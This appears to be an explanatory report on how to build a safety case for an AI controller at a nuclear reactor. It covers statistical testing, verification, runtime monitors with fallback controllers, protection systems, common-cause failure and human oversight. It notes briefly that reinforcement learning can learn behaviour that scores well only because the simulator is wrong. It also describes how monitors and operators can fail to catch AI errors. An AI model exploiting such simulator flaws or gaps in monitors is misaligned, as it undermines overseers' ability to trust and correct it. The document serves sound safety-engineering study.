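Mathematical proof can cover every input instead of a sample. The engineering firm Atkins planned to use a tool called MALPAS to prove properties of the protection software for Hinkley Point C, a British plant under construction. According to Modern Power Systems, engineers had already used the tool on reactor protection software at Sizewell B in Britain and Temelín in the Czech Republic. Littlewood and Strigini object to relying on proof alone because a proof can contain mistakes and because it applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may differ from the real ones.

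### The record in nuclear protection

Nuclear engineers have used statistical testing on conventional software for decades. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) reports that engineers at Sizewell B put the computer-based primary protection system through 5,000 simulated demands to support a failure probability of one in 1,000. Littlewood and Wright describe what appears to be the same test, without naming the reactor, and explain that the target was modest because the plant also had a simple backup system without software.

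Bishop and Povyakalo say the test was part of a programme that the regulator required, while Littlewood and Wright write that the utility volunteered it and that the licence rested on qualitative arguments.

The plan for Hinkley Point C is ten times larger. In 2017 the plant's owner, EDF, planned to run 50,000 tests on the final software release, according to *Statistical testing validates new protection software for nuclear power stations*, the University of Bristol's statement of its own influence. If the software passed them all, the results would support, at 99% confidence, a failure probability slightly below one in 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini reported in 2011 that the protection system of the proposed British reactor of this type needed a failure probability of one in a billion. The final requirement may differ, but testing on this scale can supply only part of the argument for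 a figure that low.

In British practice, the tests are therefore one kind of evidence among several. Kuball (2024), who leads statistical testing at EDF, describes an assessment with two independent legs, one covering the quality of the manufacturer's work and the other covering checks by the plant's owner or its agent. Statistical tests belong to the second leg, alongside options such as analysis of the code and records of earlier use.

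In *Development of A Statistical Testing Approach for Quantifying Safety-Related Digital System* (2017), Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues tested the digital system that controls an experimental loop at Idaho National Laboratory's Advanced Test Reactor. They drew cases from the accident sequences in the reactor's risk assessment, according to their probability, and used a physics model to calculate the pressures, temperatures and flows that the system would have measured. An automated rig then fed these readings to the real equipment and recorded whether it signalled a trip.

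None of the 10,000 cases triggered a software defect, which would exclude a failure probability above about one in 3,300 at 95% confidence. But that result depends on how the team interpreted some of the cases. They attributed one apparent failure to the test equipment, though they could not reproduce it. They also attributed a few early or late trips to inaccurate signal converters. If they had counted the apparent failure, the limit would have been one in 2,100. Testers therefore need to define a failure before they see the results.

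### Why learned systems strain the rule

The main international standard for safety electronics, IEC 61508, attaches conditions to the zero-failure rule. According to Bishop and Povyakalo, the tests must have the same distribution as real demands and be independent of one another, and testers must be able to detect every failure. These conditions are harder to meet for an AI controller than for a protection system, which comes close because it resets after each trip and the right response to every simulated accident is known.

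A controller's decisions over a day all share the same fuel, the same sensors and much of the same xenon, so they are not independent tests. The tester should instead count whole runs, each starting from a newly drawn state and lasting long enough for slow effects to develop.

Failure is also harder to define, since many different rod movements may be acceptable. It can be defined as crossing a temperature or power limit, or as missing a deadline. In *On the Reliability of AI Planning Software in Real-Time Applications*, Chen, Bastani and Tsao (1995) counted a response as successful only if the system planned it and carried it out in time. They also noted that AI planning software can fail even after programmers have removed every bug.

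The mix of tests matters most. Bishop and Povyakalo work through a case with 3,000 tests across five classes of demand, with only six tests in the rarest class. If the mix of tests matches the mix of real demands, 3,000 passes support a failure probability of at most one in 1,000 at 95% confidence. If the rare class in fact makes up 10.2% of demands instead of 0.2%, the same tests only support a limit of 40 in 1,000. Another 300 tests of that class would lower the limit to 2.2 in 1,000, and 300 more of every class would restore the original claim.

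The remedy is easy to apply, but only to classes of demand that somebody has thought of. An AI controller also changes the mix of demands it faces. If it runs the plant closer to a limit than operators did, it will meet states that are rare in the operators' records, so those records are a poor guide to how often each state will occur.

Real accidents are too rare to supply enough test cases. Suppose a certain fault happens once in 100 years of operation at each reactor. The 94 US reactors together would record about one a year, so collecting 3,000 examples would take about 3,000 years. Nearly all fault tests must therefore be run on a simulator.

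Engineers check simulators against measurements, most of which come from normal operation. A simulator is therefore likely to be least accurate for broken equipment, unusual rod positions and boiling in the wrong place, which are the conditions that matter most for a safety claim. Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because training rewards any behaviour that scores well in the simulator, including behaviour that works only because the simulator is wrong.

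A simple inequality shows the cost. Let *s* be the share of demands on which the AI passes in the simulator but would fail in the plant. Then

*p* (real) ≤ *p* (simulated) + *s*

Thirty thousand passes can bring the first term below one in 10,000. But if *s* might be as high as 1%, the claim is still about 1%, and another million simulated runs would not improve it. Engineers would need about 30,000 comparisons with the real plant to show by sampling that *s* is below one in 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about fast computers in general, arguing that once it is easy to run more tests, confidence depends on whether the test equipment and the program that judges the results can be trusted.

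### What retraining does to the evidence

Test results apply only to the version of the model that was tested. Littlewood and Strigini warn that even a repair to ordinary software can make it worse, with no limit on how much worse, and that the only way to gain confidence in the repair seems to be a long period without failures. The case for restarting the tests is stronger after retraining, which changes many parameters at once.

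Suppose an owner retrains a controller at every refuelling, which happens every 18 months. A full cycle without failure gives about 13,000 hours of operation, enough to rule out only rates above one failure in six months at 95% confidence. The operating record starts again with each new version, so this controller can never build up 34 years of experience.

Measurements of the rod's worth, tests of the mechanical stops and checks of the simulator remain valid after the model is updated, because they do not depend on its parameters. The owner can also run the old and new versions side by side on the same simulated demands. If they reach equivalent results in all *n* randomly drawn runs, the new version's failure probability exceeds the old one's by at most about 3 / *n*, at 95% confidence. This comparison is easier to automate because nobody has to decide what the right action was. But the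 owner still needs tens of thousands of runs to keep the claimed failure probability close to one in 10,000.

### Looking for failures directly

Random tests spend most of their time on easy cases. In importance sampling, engineers draw difficult conditions more often than they occur, then give each result a weight to correct for it:

*p* ≈ (1 / *n*) Σ *w*ᵢ *f*ᵢ

Here *f*ᵢ is 1 if run *i* fails and 0 if it passes, and *w*ᵢ is the condition's real probability divided by its probability in the test. Suppose a controller fails only when a sensor has drifted by more than 2 points. This drift is present in one demand out of 1,000, and the controller then fails one time in 100. Its overall failure probability is one in 100,000, so ordinary sampling would need a million runs to produce ten failures. If every test includes the drift, 1,000 runs produce ten failures, each with a weight of 1/1,000,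 and the estimate is still one in 100,000.

The saving depends on knowing where the failures are. Bishop and Povyakalo's bound for a test without failures is

max (*p*ᵢ / *n*ᵢ) × ln(1 / α)

where *p*ᵢ is the real share of demands in class *i*, *n*ᵢ is the number of tests in it, and α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. If engineers move tests from common demands to rare ones, the ratio for the common demands rises and the bound gets worse. They need some other evidence, such as a proof, that the common demands are safe.

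Engineers can also use a program to search for failures. It varies the starting state, the faults and their timing, and keeps the changes that bring the plant closer to a limit. Even one failure found this way is useful, because it shows where the operating envelope should end or what the developer has to fix. A search that finds no failures can't be used to estimate the probability of failure, because its cases are not a random sample. Engineers should therefore run the search before the tests used for that estimate and leave its cases out of the count.

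### Tests with real hardware

Part of the simulator's error comes from its models of motors, valves and sensors, which engineers can replace with real equipment. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the controller operates this equipment while a computer model simulates the rest. The US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory built such a test bed for nuclear rocket engines. Ezell (2024), in *Demonstrating autonomous controls on hardware test beds is a necessity*, describes six motor-driven control drums around a mock reactor, connected to a loop of flowing water and gas. A model calculates the chain reaction, and a furnace produces the corresponding heat. Users can simulate a drum that sticks or a pump that loses efficiency.

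Such a rig exposes slow motors, noisy readings and delays that a developer may have left out. However, it has no neutrons, and the model that simulates them treats the core as a single point, so errors in the reactor physics remain. The rig also runs in real time, so thirty thousand demands of ten minutes each would take 208 days of continuous operation.

The rig is better used to check the simulator's accuracy. If engineers draw 300 cases at random, run each on both the rig and the simulator, and get matching outcomes every time, they can be 95% confident that the two disagree in fewer than 1% of cases. This bound covers only errors that the rig can reveal.

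### Proofs about neural networks

Formal verification of a neural network aims to show that its output stays within a limit for every input in a stated range. The simplest method pushes the whole range through the network. Take a toy controller with one input *x*, a power error between 0 and 3 points, and two neurons:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*), *h*₂ = max(0, *x* − 1), output = *h*₁ − *h*₂

Over the whole range, *h*₁ lies between 0 and 3 and *h*₂ between 0 and 2, so the output lies between −2 and 3. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove that the output never exceeds 1, so the verifier splits the range at *x* = 1, where the second neuron switches on. Below 1 the output is *x*, and above 1 it is *x* − (*x* − 1) = 1, so the output never exceeds 1 for any of the infinitely many inputs in the range.

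Each neuron of this type can be on or off, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2^300 combinations, and verification tools have to rule out most of them without checking each one. A well-known test case, the experimental aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, has 45 networks, each with five inputs and 300 neurons. By 2025, the test cases in VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, ranged from networks of this size to an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. For the classifier, the tools only had to cover small changes to individual images.

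The range of inputs therefore matters as much as the size of the network. Proof over the whole operating envelope is plausible for a reactor controller with a few hundred neurons that takes in a handful of readings, but not for the 360-million-parameter language model that writes rod commands.

To prove that the reactor stays safe, a verifier has to follow the network and a model of the plant together, step by step, because a limit on the network's output is not enough. The uncertainty grows with each step, so short manoeuvres are easier to verify than a two-day xenon transient. The proof also depends on the accuracy of the plant model, so it can replace simulated runs but not the comparison with the real reactor.

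### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A detector that recognizes unfamiliar inputs and hands over to a safe fallback could, in principle, keep the AI from operating in conditions that nobody tested. But it can reject familiar inputs or accept unfamiliar ones. Researchers often set a detector to accept 95% of familiar inputs, then measure how many unfamiliar ones it also accepts. On common image benchmarks, many published detectors accept a third or more of the unfamiliar images that resemble the training set. Reactor signals may be easier or harder to tell apart, so a developer has to measure both error rates on the plant's own data.

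Neither rate would be good enough. If the detector checks the readings once a second and wrongly rejects 5% of familiar ones, it raises 4,320 false alarms a day. To raise only one a month, it could wrongly reject only about one familiar reading in 2.6 million. The developer could have the detector wait for 60 rejections in a row before raising an alarm, but then a real departure from the envelope would go unanswered for a minute.

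Missed detections limit the safety claim. Suppose that one demand in 1,000 is unfamiliar, the detector misses 30% of these, and the AI mishandles half of those it misses:

0.001 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.00015

This alone exceeds a target of one in 10,000. The 30% is also uncertain, because the test team can measure it only on unfamiliar conditions they could imagine.

### A staged trial

Since no single method gives enough evidence, a developer can widen the AI's role in steps. *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Digital Twins* (Muhlheim, Ramuhalli and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar suggestion from an NRC workshop, which was to show acceptable performance first on equipment that has no safety role. The table sketches one possible sequence for an AI controller.

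| Stage | Evidence to collect | When to stop or go back |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed data: the AI receives old plant records | Missed faults, false alarms, and simulated results of its proposed actions | It misses a fault that it is supposed to handle, or a proposed action crosses a limit in simulation |
| Shadow running: it receives live readings, but nobody acts on its output | The same, with late, missing and noisy data | The same, or the live conditions differ from the test mix |
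| Advice: operators see its proposals | Results with and without the advice | Crews do worse, or cannot check the advice in time |
| Limited authority: it acts within a physical limit | Hours without failure, use of the fallback, comparison with the conventional loop | Any action outside its permission or without an explanation |
| Wider authority: the limit is relaxed | New tests of every state that the AI can now reach | The same, with a return to the earlier limit |

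In both replay and shadow running, the plant responds to the operators rather than the AI, so the records can't show what the AI's own actions would have led to. To find out, engineers need to simulate the proposed action from the recorded state. Shadow running is still useful because live data contain faults that people may have removed from the archive. A year of shadow running at four similar reactors gives 35,000 hours. If the AI doesn't fail in that time, engineers can rule out a failure rate above one per 16 months of operation with 95% confidence.

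The developer should fix the length of each stage and the definition of a failure in advance. Otherwise the developer may be tempted to extend a disappointing trial until the figures improve. If the system fails and is repaired without retraining, Littlewood and Wright's method gives the length of the next trial.

Operating time first tests the AI's own decisions at the limited-authority stage, and the limit on its authority determines how much time is enough. If the worst the AI can do is cause an unnecessary trip, and the owner can accept one a year, three reactor-years without one are enough. If wider authority would let the AI cause an event acceptable only once a century, the same rule requires 300 reactor-years. Few developers could wait that long, so the case for wider authority has to rest on physical limits, proof and well-checked simulation, with operating experience as supporting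 evidence.

Surveillance continues after the last stage. If the AI handed over to its fallback about once a month during the trial, four or more handovers in a month should happen by chance only about 2% of the time, and would justify an investigation. The owner can also replay a fixed set of inputs periodically to confirm that the installed model still gives identical outputs, and compare predicted with measured power to detect changes in the plant. Finally, the owner can count real demands by class to check whether the mix still matches the tests. If a class that made up 0.2% of the tests reaches 2% of demands, the original failure probability no longer holds, even if the AI has not failed.

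## Does a separate protection system remove the need to trust the AI?

An owner who can't wait 300 reactor-years for operating experience can try to move the burden of proof from the AI to the equipment around it. The AI controls power within limits, and a simple, conventionally qualified protection system can always trip the reactor, so a mistake by the AI reduces output but doesn't hurt anyone. Winther and Fredriksen (2025) make this case for hazardous industries generally in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*. The constraints needed to make an AI demonstrably safe, they argue, would remove much of the reason for using it, so it is better to rely on other equipment for safety. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) agree in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, and treat learned components as untrusted black boxes that something outside them has to check while they run.

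The argument that a separate protection system removes the need to trust the AI is strong for a sudden rise in power, because a reactor trip ends the rise within seconds. It is weaker for damage that builds up while every reading stays within its limit, and it hardly applies to mistakes made after the reactor has shut down.

### From the AI's command to the trip

Engineers call the basic arrangement the Simplex architecture, and aircraft already use versions of it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, a ground-collision avoidance system whose backup controller flies a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre.

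In a reactor, the AI might move a whole bank of rods to hold power between 47% and 53%, with a trip at 60%. (The figures in this section are illustrative unless a source is named.) Each second, the equipment goes through these steps:

1. The AI reads the power and proposes a rod movement.
2. A limiter, which can be a short program or part of the motor's hardware, cuts back any movement that is too fast or too large.
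3. A monitor checks the state of the reactor. If it is acceptable, the AI's command goes to the motor. Otherwise the monitor switches the motor to a plain controller, such as the plant's original control loop.
4. If power still reaches 60%, the protection system drops the shutdown rods, using its own sensors and logic, whatever the other equipment is doing.

The monitor has to switch early enough for the plain controller to work. Suppose the limiter keeps any rise in power below 0.2 percentage points a second, and it takes 12 seconds to detect the problem, switch over and stop the rise. Power could climb by up to 0.2 × 12 = 2.4 points, so the monitor must switch by 57.6% to keep it from exceeding 60%. If power could rise by 0.5 points a second, the monitor would have to switch by 54%, which is so close to the AI's normal band that ordinary noise might trigger the switch.

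The monitor needs to check more than power. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) defines the recoverable states as those from which the plain controller can take over and keep the plant within its limits from then on. The monitor can test for this by calculating what would happen if the AI ran for one more cycle and the plain controller ran after that. In a large core, the AI might leave the xenon so unevenly spread that power is normal now but the plain controller can't keep the core balanced six hours later. A monitor that uses only present readings would switch too late. Forecasting the xenon would let it switch in time, but that requires a reactor model, which someone has to verify.

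The basic design protects only against faults in the AI controller, so the monitor and plain controller must run correctly in every cycle. If all three share a computer and the AI overloads it, the monitor may stop. The monitor and plain controller should therefore run on separate hardware from the AI.

It is also unclear when the AI should get control back. In the traditional design, the plain controller keeps control permanently once it takes over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) reports that there has been relatively little work on returning control to the AI. If control returned automatically, the AI could repeatedly push power up and the plain controller bring it back down. At a reactor, an operator could return the AI to service after someone has found out what went wrong.

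### The confinement argument

Bye (2026) makes the nuclear version of the argument in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, presented at the PSAM 18 risk conference in Pittsburgh in July 2026. He starts with a learned controller from the chemical industry that held the level of a tank where a conventional PID controller couldn't be used. The learned controller reportedly worked perfectly once trained, and Bye asks what a nuclear plant would require of it.

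One proposal is to confine the AI controller by giving it only a few inputs and outputs. The proposal follows the three questions that the NRC uses to define risk. Confinement limits what can go wrong, testing the confined controller shows how likely that is, and back-up safety systems deal with the consequences. The safety claim can then rest on the conventional systems instead of the AI.

Bye's main conclusion is still that AI should not operate in the control loop without human oversight and control. He asks what criteria would show that a system is confined, and whether there are hidden links or common-cause failures that nobody has thought of.

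An AI can affect a separate protection system without any cable between them, because the plant itself connects them. Suppose an AI in a pressurised water reactor is confined to one level sensor and one feedwater valve. If it feeds too much cold water to a steam generator, the coolant returning to the reactor gets colder and power rises. The colder coolant is also denser, so fewer neutrons reach the detectors outside the reactor vessel, and they read low. The protection system therefore underestimates the rise in power. Designers allow for this effect, but only over the temperatures they have analysed. Confining the AI can remove the need to trust it only if the AI can't push the plant outside that range.

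### What sharing a sensor does

US rules permit some connection between control and protection systems. General Design Criterion 24, one of the requirements that the NRC's *Criteria for Safety Systems* (1996) applies to instruments and controls, sets the limits. If any single control component fails, or any single protection channel shared with the control system is lost, the remaining equipment must still meet all the reliability, redundancy and independence requirements for a protection system. Interconnections must also be limited so that they do not significantly impair safety.

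The usual four-channel protection system trips the reactor when two channels vote for it. Suppose the AI gets its power reading from channel A. If that sensor drifts low, the AI withdraws rods to make up for the apparent shortfall. Real power rises, but channel A still reads low and will not vote for a trip. The fault that caused the rise therefore also leaves only three channels to detect it.

The table shows how many more channels could fail before the system could no longer trip the reactor.

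| Protection channels in service | AI's separate sensor fails low | AI's shared sensor fails low |
|---|---|---|
| Four | Two | One |
| Four, with one bypassed for testing | One | None |
| Three | One | None |

Sharing a sensor in effect uses up one of the spare channels. This is tolerable with all four channels in service, because the other three still form a system that can survive a failure, but it is not tolerable in the other two rows.

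IEEE 603, the main US standard for nuclear safety systems, also covers the case where a single event can make a control system create a dangerous condition and disable the channels meant to protect against it. The design must then include other channels or equipment that the event doesn't affect. The NRC's *Guidance for the Power, Instrumentation, and Control Portions of Safety Systems*, a draft guide to the standard's 2018 edition issued in December 2025, extends this principle to data. Faults in data links must not spread between safety systems and equipment of a lower class. Under the draft, hardware that passes signals in only one direction is an acceptable way to prevent unauthorised access to the safety systems.

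A one-way link would stop a faulty AI from writing to the protection system, but a bad sensor that feeds both would still give both wrong readings. Conventional control systems usually handle this by reading several channels and using the middle value, so that one bad reading has little effect. An AI that takes in fifty signals is harder to protect this way, because it may have learned to rely heavily on one of them.

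Research reactors offer little evidence on this question. NRC guidance doesn't require most non-power reactors to separate their protection systems from their other instruments. The PUR-1 trial, in which the safety systems kept final control of the reactor, therefore didn't test the separation that a power reactor needs.

### Counting the challenges

Each time the AI pushes the plant to a trip limit, it challenges the protection system. If the AI does this *f* times a year, and the protection system fails on a fraction *q* of demands, then

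unprotected events per year = *f* × *q*

If an AI needlessly challenges the protection system once a year, and the system has a one in 10,000 chance of failing each time, the plant can expect one unprotected event in 10,000 years. With ten challenges a year, the same system would leave the plant unprotected ten times as often, or once in 1,000 years. US reactors average less than one unplanned trip a year from all causes, so ten more a year would be a large increase.

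The monitor and plain controller help by reducing *f*. If they catch nine of every ten errors that would otherwise cause a trip, ten such errors a year produce one challenge. Winther and Fredriksen therefore describe the AI in such a plant as mainly a reliability problem, because its mistakes cause shutdowns instead of accidents. They also argue that the AI could keep learning in service, since the safety case does not depend on what is inside it.

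That last step needs more care, because the failure probability depends on which demands the AI creates. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, studied this with a simulated car. A neural network drove, and a separate monitor with its own laser sensor could brake in an emergency. They recorded the network's crashes at several stages of training, then replayed them with the monitor on to see which it would have prevented. Training the network further could make the monitor less effective, because a growing share of the remaining crashes were of kinds it couldn't handle. The network could even become safer while the car as a whole became less safe.

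The same could happen at a reactor. Suppose the protection system misses one in 100,000 power rises across the whole core, but one in 1,000 rises limited to one side, which fewer detectors pick up.

| Controller | General rises a year | One-sided rises a year | Unprotected events a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 9 | 1 | 0.0011 |
| After retraining | 1 | 2 | 0.0020 |

Retraining has cut the challenges from ten a year to three and nearly doubled the rate of unprotected events. A reactor has an advantage over the car because designers set its trip limits by analyzing many possible faults. But General Design Criterion 25 requires the protection system to keep the fuel within its limits only for any *single* malfunction of the reactivity controls, such as accidental rod withdrawal. An AI that controls rods, boron and feedwater could get all three wrong at once. The developer must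 either show that the analysis covers such combinations or prevent the AI from commanding them.

### When one cause defeats both

Multiplying *f* by *q* also assumes independence, meaning that whatever made the AI err doesn't make the protection system more likely to fail. Let β be the share of challenges whose cause also disables the protection system. The rate is then

*f* × [β + (1 − β) *q*]

If β is only one in 1,000, the results change greatly:

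| Needless challenges a year | Years per unprotected event, if independent | Years per unprotected event, if β = 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | about 900 |
| 10 | 1,000 | about 90 |

A more reliable protection system would hardly help. Even if it failed only once in a million demands, one challenge a year would still lead to an unprotected event about every 1,000 years, nearly always because of the common cause. Nobody can measure β by waiting for failures, because showing that it is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 challenges without a shared failure. The evidence therefore has to come from examining the design.

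A protection system built without AI has an advantage because it is unlikely to contain the same software fault as a neural network. According to operating experience cited by *GURU* (2026), the main common-cause concern in digital nuclear equipment is faults shared by every identical copy of a program, so a second copy of the AI would make a poor monitor. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) adds that learned components often have correlated faults, which ordinary redundancy doesn't remove. Bloomfield and Rushby accept a guard that uses AI where nothing else can do the job, provided that it differs from the system it guards. Reactor power is easy to measure, so a monitor for it doesn't need AI.

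The AI and the protection system can also fail together from a common cause outside the program. The NRC warns that shared networks, controllers, power supplies and display stations can make plant systems less independent. A technician might calibrate the AI's sensors and the protection sensors with the same faulty instrument. If the developer trained the AI on the computer model that engineers used to set the trip limits, an error in the model could lead the AI to put the plant in a dangerous state and also leave the limit for that state too high. An intruder could also attack both systems deliberately, at a time of their choosing.

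Common-cause failure has disabled protection equipment before. At the Salem plant in New Jersey in February 1983, an automatic trip signal failed to open either of two redundant breakers because the same part had stuck in both. An operator tripped the reactor by hand about half a minute later. The NRC's design criteria call for designers to consider such concurrent failures in both the protection system and the reactivity controls. A separate rule, 10 CFR 50.62, requires measures to reduce the risk when an expected disturbance occurs and the reactor fails to trip. Pressurised water reactors, for example, must have other equipment to stop the turbine and start emergency feedwater. A disturbance without a trip therefore does not necessarily lead to an accident, but the AI's path to that extra equipment needs the same scrutiny as its path to the protection system.

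Some plants also have a diverse actuation system, which uses different technology to do part of the protection system's job. According to the IAEA, countries have not agreed on how much diversity is enough.

### What a trip does not fix

Some damage builds up without any measured value crossing a trip limit. Suppose a pipe connection can withstand 20,000 temperature swings of a certain size, and its designers expected a little under one a day for 60 years. An AI that makes small, frequent power adjustments might cause one every hour. The connection would then use up its 20,000 swings in 2.3 years while every reading stayed normal. Periodic inspections might find the cracks, but only if the owner inspected more often.

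A trip can also come too early to help, as at Three Mile Island, where the core melted in the hours after the reactor had tripped. Suppose that a day after a large reactor shuts down, maintenance staff have drained its coolant down to 100 tonnes at 60 °C. The 14 megawatts of decay heat will bring it to the boil in

(100,000 kg × 4,200 J/kg°C × 40 °C) / 14,000,000 W = 1,200 seconds

or 20 minutes, if cooling stops. An AI that closed the wrong valve at that point would face no trip, because the rods are already in. Operators may also have blocked some of the automatic emergency cooling signals, since low pressure is normal in a plant that has shut down.

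ONR aims to prevent situations in which a single fault can lead directly to an accident with nothing to stop it. For slow wear and for cooling after shutdown, the monitor and the plain controller may be all that stands in the way. Winther and Fredriksen set out what a developer has to prove when no independent safety function exists:

- The monitor detects that the plant is leaving its bounds and switches over before the state is unsafe.
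- The plain controller can then keep the plant safe.
- Neither the AI nor the monitor can make the plain controller fail.

These are safety claims, so the monitor and plain controller would need far stronger evidence than in a plant where they only prevent needless trips. To limit wear, the monitor would have to count temperature swings as well as check their size. The simplest way to address the risk from decay heat is to disconnect the AI whenever the reactor trips and give it no role during shutdown. That would rule out the Korean controllers for cooling the plant down, which are designed for these conditions.

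Needless trips also cause harm. Each one cools hot metal quickly, so designers allow for only a limited number. If they allowed for 400 in 40 years, ten needless trips a year would use up the allowance, leaving none for trips from other causes. Each trip also requires the plant to switch to removing decay heat. If that fails once in 100,000 trips, ten trips a year would lead to a loss of cooling once in 10,000 years, which is as often as the protection system itself would fail if challenged once a year.

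A trip also affects the grid, because other plants have to replace the output of a 1,000-megawatt reactor within seconds. If they can't, the grid may fail and cut off the outside electricity that runs the reactor's cooling pumps, so the plant must use its emergency supply. Where a single reactor supplies a mine or an Arctic town, a shutdown that is safe for the reactor may endanger people by cutting off their electricity and heat until somebody restarts the reactor or starts a diesel generator.

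### How passive safety changes the answer

Some small reactors can lose both their pumps and their protection system without damage, because physical effects limit the power and carry away the heat. Engineers demonstrated this in April 1986 on the Experimental Breeder Reactor II in Idaho, which produced about 62 megawatts of heat. They disabled the automatic trip and shut off the pumps at full power. The coolant heated up, the reactivity fell, and the reactor shut itself down without damage. In another test the same day, they blocked the reactor's heat removal, and it again shut itself down without damage.

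In the calculation, passive safety adds a third factor, the share of unprotected events that the reactor doesn't survive. If this is one in 100, then ten challenges a year to a protection system that fails once in 10,000 demands would cause damage once in

1 / (10 × 0.0001 × 0.01) = 100,000 years

If one challenge in 1,000 shares a cause with a protection failure, the figure is still about 9,000 years. Passive safety therefore helps more than a better protection system could, because it still works when the sensors and software have failed together. It also makes Bye's exception more plausible. He thinks full autonomy might be acceptable where the worst case is tolerable, such as on the Moon or underground at a remote site, but expects ordinary industrial plants to keep human oversight.

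The developer must still show that passive safety works from every state in which the AI could leave the plant. The Idaho tests removed cooling, but an AI that moves rods can add reactivity. The developer must also analyse overcooling separately, because the feedback that lowers power when the coolant gets hot raises it when the coolant gets cold. Engineers have to measure these effects in the finished reactor and repeat the measurements as the fuel ages. They also have to confirm that the AI can't close an air duct or valve that the passive cooling depends on.

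Passive safety doesn't reduce needless trips or wear, and a single-reactor grid may need the AI to be reliable even when the core is in no danger. The NRC's 2025 draft guide recognises that developers of reactors with inherent or passive safety may be able to justify alternatives to some IEEE 603 criteria. A developer might count the same benefit twice by using passive safety to justify a simpler protection system, then citing both as reasons to accept an AI on little evidence. If the simpler system fails on one demand in 100 instead of one in 10,000, ten demands a year would cause damage once in 1,000 years, even with the same passive features.

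## Can human operators catch the AI's mistakes?

Developers usually rely on operators to catch AI mistakes that neither passive safety nor a protection system covers, such as those involving slow wear or cooling after shutdown. Kim and colleagues call the problem with this an "automation conundrum". Automation makes the system more reliable, but the people supervising it become less aware of what the plant is doing and less likely to take over successfully. Operators may therefore be less effective as a backup when the AI is better. Experiments with licensed crews support this less clearly than laboratory studies do, but a prominent nuclear experiment used automation that worked correctly, so it did not test how crews respond to bad advice.

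### How supervision weakens

Situation awareness means knowing the current values of the important readings, understanding what they mean together, and anticipating what will happen next. Operators get much of this from adjusting valves by hand, and they can lose it when the adjustments are automated, even if every reading is still displayed. Suppose a small coolant leak grows by 0.1 kilograms a second every minute, while a controller keeps the pressuriser level at 50% by pumping in more water. The level looks normal for an hour. Then the pump reaches its limit of 6 kilograms a second, the level starts to fall, and the crew has to take over when the leak is far larger than it was when they could have found it by watching the pump. The American Nuclear Society's *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation* adds that operators of new reactors will have few physical cues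 and will depend entirely on their displays to notice that something is wrong.

Overreliance on advice can begin as a sensible habit. Suppose an AI diagnoses faults correctly 99% of the time, and an operator's own quick check is right 95% of the time, independently of the AI. Only the AI is right in 4.95% of cases (0.99 × 0.05) and only the operator in 0.95% (0.01 × 0.95), so when just one of them is right, it is the AI 84% of the time. An operator who always defers to the AI makes fewer mistakes than one who always trusts the quick check, but catches none of the AI's mistakes. If the AI blames a falling water level on a faulty sensor and an operator suspects a leak, the AI's good record is a reason to drop the matter, even though a second level gauge would settle it. The operator also gets little practice at disagreeing. If the AI makes one recommendation a shift and one in 1,000 is wrong,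 an operator who works 180 shifts a year will encounter a mistake about every five and a half years.

Skills decay when people stop using them. Controlling feedwater by hand at low power, for example, takes practice because adding cold water can make the level in a steam generator drop before it rises, and an inexperienced operator may add too much. If an AI normally does this job, the operator who takes over may have last practised in a simulator months ago. Pilots have reported the same problem. In a survey described by the Flight Safety Foundation, respondents called the loss of traditional flying skills a significant issue in 33% of 105 responses, though the survey recorded opinions and did not measure performance. Simulator sessions can slow the decay if they include manual control.

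Finally, the crew may run out of time. For actions in the control room, guidance from the NRC treats the time a crew needs as a lognormal distribution with a spread of 0.28, as Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) explain in *NuHF-Claw*. If the median time needed is *m* and the time available is *t*, the chance of acting too late is

P(late) = 1 − Φ[ln(*t* / *m*) / 0.28]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the feedwater fault described earlier, the operators had about a minute after the AI's diagnosis. If the median time needed is 30 seconds, only 0.7% of responses come too late. If the crew spends the first 20 seconds realising that the AI has stopped responding, the figure rises to 15%, and if it spends 30 seconds, to 50%.

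### What licensed crews did in simulators

Researchers call the expected trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise the meta-analysis of 18 studies that supports it. With more automation, people did better at routine work and had a lower workload, but they had less situation awareness and did worse when the automation failed. These losses were most likely once the automation went beyond analysing information and began to choose actions. In the feedwater example, that is the step from diagnosing a failed pump to recommending a power reduction.

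These results may not apply to a control room. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four of the 18 studies used participants who weren't students, and one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. Students can learn a laboratory task in a few hours, whereas licensed operators have years of experience with one kind of plant.

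Much of the evidence on licensed operators comes from the Halden project in Norway, which runs experiments in full-scope simulators that model a whole plant and its control room. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) reanalysed three studies from Halden and one from the French utility EDF.

| Study | What the automation did | Result of the reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
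| Halden, 1998 | Different mixes of automatic devices in six scenarios | Almost any ranking of the scenarios by level of automation was possible, depending on the formula |
| EDF, 2002 | Carried out more or less of a procedure | More efficient routine work, but no effect on handling failures, situation awareness or workload |
| Halden, 2002 | Carried out more or less of a procedure | Better situation awareness and no loss in handling failures, but operators reported more difficulty staying in the loop |
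| Halden, 2009 | Took the plant from cold start-up to 50% power | 17 probable cases of operators out of the loop, but no expected loss of performance after expert review |

The EDF study is the weakest evidence because its participants worked alone and did not have to use the procedure system. The presentation also describes them as mostly engineers in one place and as licensed operators in another.

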